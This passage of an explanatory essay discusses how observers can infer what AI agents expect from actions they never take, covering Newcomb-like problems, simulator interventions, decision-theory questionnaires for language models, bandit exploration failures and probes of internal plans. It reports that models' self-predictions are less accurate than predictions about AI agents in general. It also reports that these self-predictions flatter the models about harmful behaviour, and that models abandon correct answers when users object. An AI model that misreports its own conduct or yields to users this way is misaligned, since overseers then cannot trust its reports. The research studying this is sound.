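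Running the test in Newcomb's problem wouldn't solve this. Suppose a habitual two-boxer is given the goal of taking one box in each of the next ten rounds, and has to bet on how many of those boxes will be full. If it commits to one-boxing before the predictor makes its predictions, the commitment can affect them. A CDT agent would then expect full boxes for the same reason as an EDT agent, because the theories disagree only about choices made after the prediction. The new goal also changes the policy that the predictor responds to, so the agent's bets may not apply to its usual situation.

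Changing an agent's goal also leaves some questions about its causal beliefs unanswered. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes turns on a lamp and a buzzer in the same step. An agent that knows how often each combination occurs can plan for any goal involving them without knowing whether the lamp sets off the buzzer or the buzzer sets off the lamp. If someone removed the bulb, the agent would need to know this to predict whether the buzzer would still sound. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. To learn what an agent believes about causes, an observer may therefore have to change its environment.

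### Changing the surroundings

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* shows that an agent's past behaviour may reveal little about how it would respond to such a change. In its main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how often each works for patients with and without high blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The AI then has to treat people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level.

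| Share of patients helped | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either causal model | 60% | 40% |
| Patients on the drug, first causal model | 80% | 20% |
| Patients on the drug, second causal model | 40% | 80% |

Both causal models fit everything the AI has seen and done, but they lead to different treatment recommendations for the new patients. The paper shows that observing the AI in several environments can narrow down which causal models it might be using, but assumes that the AI sometimes makes each available decision in the original environment. If the AI never made one of those decisions, the observer would have less evidence.

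An observer who can run the agent in a simulator can make the change and see how the agent responds. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes how to return a trained agent to an earlier moment, alter one feature of the situation and run it again. In one test, an agent that had to find a reward at the left or right end of a maze had trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, indicated the reward's location. When the researchers left the maze alone and the reward was on the left, the agent went left 99.6% of the time. When they placed the reward on the left independently of the floor, it went left only 53.6% of the time, because it had been following the floor. An agent trained with every combination of floor and location still went left 99.6% of the time.

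The simulator also lets an observer force steps that the agent would never take by itself. In another maze, a cue at the start showed which way to turn at the end of a wide corridor. Déletang and colleagues pushed the agent to the opposite wall partway along. An agent with an internal memory still turned correctly 99.6% of the time. An agent without one had been using its position by the wall as a reminder of the cue, and its success rate for one of the two cues fell from 99% to about 11%.

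What an agent does after a forced action can be evidence of what it had expected the action to bring, though the two aren't the same. If an observer who knows the step size of learners A and B forces copies of them to pull the untried lever, the number of pulls before each copy switches reveals its original estimate. The original learners still hold those estimates, because only the copies have learned from the pulls.

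None of this is possible if the observer has only a recording. Déletang and colleagues describe an agent that enters whichever of two rooms is open and picks up a red pill instead of a green one. With a simulator, they could reset the agent, open the other room instead, and see whether it still chose red. Without one, they trained one agent to seek red pills and another to seek green ones, assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be either type, and calculated a 99.2% chance that it would have chosen red in the other room too. They warn that such answers can't be checked against what actually happens, and that without a suitable group of similar agents, "we cannot hope to make meaningful counterfactual claims".

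The warning also applies to a recording of a learner that only ever pulled the safe lever. If 70 out of 100 similarly trained learners switched levers when the payoff fell to 3, an observer might reasonably give this learner a 70% chance of switching. That figure would come entirely from the other learners, and would be a poor guide if this learner had started with different estimates.

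## Do a model's answers or its internal states supply what its choices leave out?

An observer can ask a language model what it expected from an action it avoided, but could not ask learners A and B about the lever they avoided. An observer who has the network, and not just a record of its behaviour, can also look for the answer in its internal activity.

### A questionnaire about Newcomb-like problems

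In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem. The current version, DTBench, has 537 questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities. Of these, 407 are capability questions, which have correct answers, and 130 are attitude questions, which don't.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both attitude and capability questions. One attitude question describes two exact copies of an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma, where one copy chooses first but the other can't see its choice. The possible answers are "cooperate" and "defect". One capability question asks whether Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask.

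The division matters because a model that takes both boxes may be following CDT or may have misunderstood the problem. The best models are now unlikely to have misunderstood it. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right, compared with 40% for random guessing. But a model that can work out what each theory recommends can give either theory's answer, whatever rule its own choices follow.

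Some attitude questions also measure something other than attitude. The forum thread *opus 4 7 part 1 the model card* quotes one about whether a programmer's AI assistant must warn the programmer after noticing that a training program will make an agent behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who favours EDT could also think that no warning is needed.

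### Training that changes the answers

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tests whether training a model's choices also changes its opinions. The model, Kimi K2.6, read stories in which it played a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In one, two market stalls each hold or slash their prices. Each stall gets 1 point if both hold and 0 if both slash. If only one slashes, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

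Kimi answered each story 16 times, and each answer's grade was its average score against the other 15. If eight answers hold and eight slash, an answer that holds meets seven that hold and eight that slash, and averages −0.07, while one that slashes averages 1.07. Training therefore reinforces slashing, even though every answer would score 1 if all 16 held and 0 if all 16 slashed. Bell and colleagues' learner, which faces a predictor that reads its policy, drifts towards two-boxing because it too compares actions while its overall policy stays fixed.

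After 70 training steps, 24 of Kimi's answers to the attitude questions had moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 had moved the other way. When asked an open-ended question about which decision theory is correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. So in this case Kimi's answers did change with its behaviour, even on abstract questions.

The answers also depended on the question's wording. Before training, Kimi never said that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, and afterwards it said so 18 times out of 20. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it said no all 20 times, both before and after training. Its reasoning suggests that the forum's name led it to agree with the forum's usual view that cooperating is rational.

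A sample of Kimi's reasoning from the start of training shows another influence, which is guessing what the puzzle's author wants. The reasoning first calls slashing the dominant choice, then reverses its conclusion several times, and notes that the mention of identical copies "is meant to push toward" cooperation. If a model answers partly by guessing in this way, its answer is weak evidence about what it would do in a situation that didn't look like a puzzle.

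### What one-boxing leaves open

In early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* reported an informal test of seven leading models on Newcomb's problem, in which all seven took one box. When the large prize was cut from $1 million to $1,001, with $1,000 in the other box, one model declined to answer, two switched to taking both boxes, and four still took one.

EDT itself recommends switching to both boxes unless the predictor is almost perfect, though the post treats staying as a sign of principle and switching as a sign of calculation. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,001, or about $991, and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001, or about $1,010. One box is better only if the accuracy is above 99.95%. A model that switched could therefore be following EDT, and so could one that stayed, if it assumed the predictor was perfect.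 Grok 4 is harder to classify because it calculated roughly $990 and $1,010 and still took one box, which neither EDT nor CDT recommends at that accuracy.

The post also reports the models' answers to the smoking lesion problem, and all six that answered said they would smoke. CDT recommends smoking, while EDT in its simplest form doesn't, so one-boxing was not enough to show that these models follow EDT. One-boxing and smoking together fit *functional decision theory* (FDT), which tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. FDT recommends one-boxing because the predictor may run the procedure, and smoking because the gene doesn't. The post acknowledges that more sophisticated versions of EDT may also allow smoking.

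For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered the Kimi experiment's open question, and each named FDT all 100 times. A DTBench score for agreement with EDT can therefore come from a model that would say it follows a different theory.

### Asking a model what it would do

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well such statements predict what models do, using nine behavioural evaluations, none of them about decision theory. One measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, with a separate rate for each school or university subject. They compared the measured rates with various predictions, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match in pattern and 0 for none. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning.

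| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

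A model's predictions about itself were thus no better than its predictions about AI agents in general. They were also more flattering when the behaviour was harmful, putting its rate 0.15 lower on average. The three newest models described themselves no better. Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped a little, but it also changed that behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

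Models do better when the question is about the world. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* traced capable models' varied answers to a single underlying belief. It used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game, and how a social science experiment turned out. Models gave a probability in some answers and made a decision in others, such as whether to test the patient. For the most capable models, the probability answers alone predicted the decisions well, and a directly stated probability was a fairly good measure of the underlying belief. Weaker models were much less consistent. Beliefs also shifted as a model reasoned, so a probability stated at the start may not be the one behind the eventual choice.

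A model can give a good probability estimate and still make a bad decision. According to *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), this can happen because the stakes distort the model's belief or because the model misapplies the consequences of its actions. To separate these causes, the paper first asks the model for its belief from the evidence alone, then keeps the evidence fixed while changing the payoffs and the wording.

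For untaken actions, these results suggest asking "What would the other lever pay?" rather than "What would you do?" or "Which rule do you follow?" The first question is about the world, and capable models' answers to such questions match their decisions fairly well. In Newcomb's problem, however, an action's payoff depends on what the model tends to do, so a question about payoffs is also partly about the model.

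### Language models at the levers

Experimenters have also given language models the lever problem itself, usually as buttons or slot machines that pay out with fixed probabilities. Each round, the model reads what has happened so far and picks an option.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model could delegate a task to either of two other agents, one better than the other. Each model had 30 runs of 50 rounds. A standard algorithm that favours options it has seldom tried soon found the better agent and mostly used it. The language models usually committed to one agent within a few rounds, and in many runs they chose the worse one and stayed with it.

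*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) had models choose repeatedly between two levers. In one condition, both levers gave a reward 25% of the time. In the other, one gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. In both conditions, once the models favoured one lever, they seldom rechecked the other. Making their outputs more random changed their surface behaviour but not their underlying strategy. The paper infers from these choices that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. As with learner B, this inference depends on assuming the right learning rule.

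An untried option isn't always one that the model rates badly. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma2 models 50 rounds with 10 or 20 buttons. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, tried only 65% of the 10 buttons and 45% of the 20, on average. In a further test, the researchers had this model write out a standard exploration formula, calculate each button's score and then act on the result. The score adds a bonus for buttons with few trials. The calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet when it did, the model took the highest-scoring button 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it took the best of those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 64%.)

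By the paper's definitions, each action in that 58% was the best among the buttons already tried but not the best overall, so the button with the top score was one the model had never pressed. An observer who saw only the presses would conclude that the model expected little from that button, although the model had just written that the button was worth trying. Making the model press every button once at the start brought its performance close to the standard algorithm's.

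In the best-known of these experiments, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024) gave GPT-4 five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 permanently stopped pressing the best button in more than 60% of 20 runs, each 500 rounds long. The paper calls this a *suffix failure*. *DORA Explorer* (2026) also uses the measure, counting runs in which the model never chooses the best option in the second half.

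Early bad luck is enough to cause such failures in a greedy learner. Suppose the learner presses each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average. The best button pays nothing on its first press 40% of the time, leaving its average at 0. The chance that at least one of the other four pays on its first press is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. That button's average can fall later but can never reach 0, so the learner never returns to the best one. This sequence alone causes failure in 35% of runs, and in the researchers' simulations the greedy algorithm stopped pressing the best button in 48%.

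GPT-4 failed about as often, but not always in the same way. The table shows results for 100 rounds, with 10 runs per GPT-4 prompt.

| Learner | Runs with no press of the best button in the second half | Rounds spent on the button with the highest average so far |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-4, given a list of past results | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, given each button's average | 60% | 99% |
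| GPT-4, given averages, a hint to explore and room to reason | 0% | 69% |

When the prompt supplied the averages, GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like the greedy algorithm, which suggests that it avoided the best button because that button's average was low. When the prompt gave only a list of past results, GPT-4 pressed a button other than the one with the highest average so far about half the time, and still abandoned the best button in half the runs. In those runs it may have miscalculated the averages, or repeated its earlier choices regardless of their results. Schmied and colleagues found such repetition in the smallest Gemma2 model, which overwhelmingly copied the most frequent action in its history, even when that action gave low rewards.

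Ten runs are few, and GPT-4 and Gemma2 are now old models, so these failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. The ambiguity remains for any model, because a suffix failure is defined only by which buttons the model presses. A model may abandon a button because it thinks the button's average reward is low, because it thinks finding out isn't worth the extra presses, or because it fails to act on its own estimate. The experimenter could ask for the estimate, preferably from a copy of the model, since the question might prompt the original to try the button again.

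### Reading the estimates from inside

An observer doesn't need to ask a value-based network, such as one that plays Atari games by Q-learning, about the actions it never takes, because in each situation the network outputs an estimate for every available action. If learners A and B were networks of this kind, an observer could read their estimates for the untried lever, 0 and 4.9, without waiting for the safe lever to get worse.

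The computations in other networks aren't labelled, so researchers use *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes on a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Nobody had given the network a model of the game or a planning procedure.

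Bush and colleagues trained two probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. For each square, one probe predicted whether the network would later step onto it and from which direction, and the other predicted whether the network would push a box off that square and which way. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network's activity contained more information about its future moves than a simple classifier could get from the position. Mapped over the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the network started on an obvious route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one.

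The routes may still not guide the network's moves, because a probe can detect information that a network carries but doesn't use. Many game-playing networks, for example, have one output that selects actions and another that predicts future reward for use only in training. The prediction may be accurate, but changing it during a game wouldn't affect the network's actions. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the internal activity that represented the plan, and found that they could make the network form and carry out a different one.

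A decoded estimate of an action's value has to pass the same test. Changing the estimate should change the choice, but only if the change is large enough to reverse the ranking of the actions. Learner B values the safe lever at 5 and the untried one at 4.9, so raising the second estimate by 0.2 should make B switch, but raising it by 0.05 should not. If we set that estimate to 6, B should pull the untried lever when the safe one is worth 5 but not when it is worth 7. An intervention that made B pull the untried lever in both cases would have triggered the action without a comparison of values.

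Finding the estimate is harder for an action the agent never takes. Bush and colleagues could train their probes because the rest of each game showed where the network went, but no later event shows what a network expected from a move it didn't make. Researchers could simulate the move and train a probe on the outcome, but the probe would then be learning to predict what would really happen, and might miss or correct a false belief the network had about the move. They could instead train the probe on actions the network takes and apply it to the others, which assumes that the network represents both in the same way. The intervention test can check that assumption, since a wrongly decoded value would predict the wrong switching point.

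### From a value to the reason for it

Suppose the values decoded from a network in Newcomb's problem pass every such test. The network values taking one box at 9 and taking both at 6, and changing these numbers changes its choice. It could be an EDT agent that believes the predictor is right 90% of the time. It could also have averaged its past rewards without representing the predictor, or it could be choosing by causal effects and believe that its choice causes the opaque box to be full.

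An observer who could also find and change the network's estimate of the predictor's accuracy could rule out some of these explanations. If the observer lowers that estimate from 90% to 60%, an EDT agent's values become 6 for taking one box and 9 for taking both, so it switches to taking both. An agent that only averages past rewards keeps its values of 9 and 6. An ordinary CDT agent, which would have taken both boxes from the start, still values taking both at 5 more than taking one. But an agent that believes its choice determines, with 90% reliability, whether the box is filled would respond exactly as the EDT agent does. To separate those two, the observer would have to find and change the network's belief about what causes what.

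The same difficulty arises with the three agents that take the five-dollar bill over the ten. One collects fives, one suspects the ten is forged, and one has found a spurious proof. If they were networks with a decodable value for the ten, that value would be below 5 in all three, and raising it far enough would make each of them take the ten. This test would show that the value controls the choice, but not which of the three reasons made the value low.

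The observer would still need the earlier experiments, such as certifying the ten or shortening the thinking time, but could now track the decoded value of the ten as well as the choice. If the doubter half trusts the bank, a certificate might raise that value from 1 to 4. The doubter would still take the five, but the rise in value would show that its doubts were about the bill.

Raising the value until the prover took the ten would make its spurious conclusion false, as would giving it a new goal that led it to take the ten.
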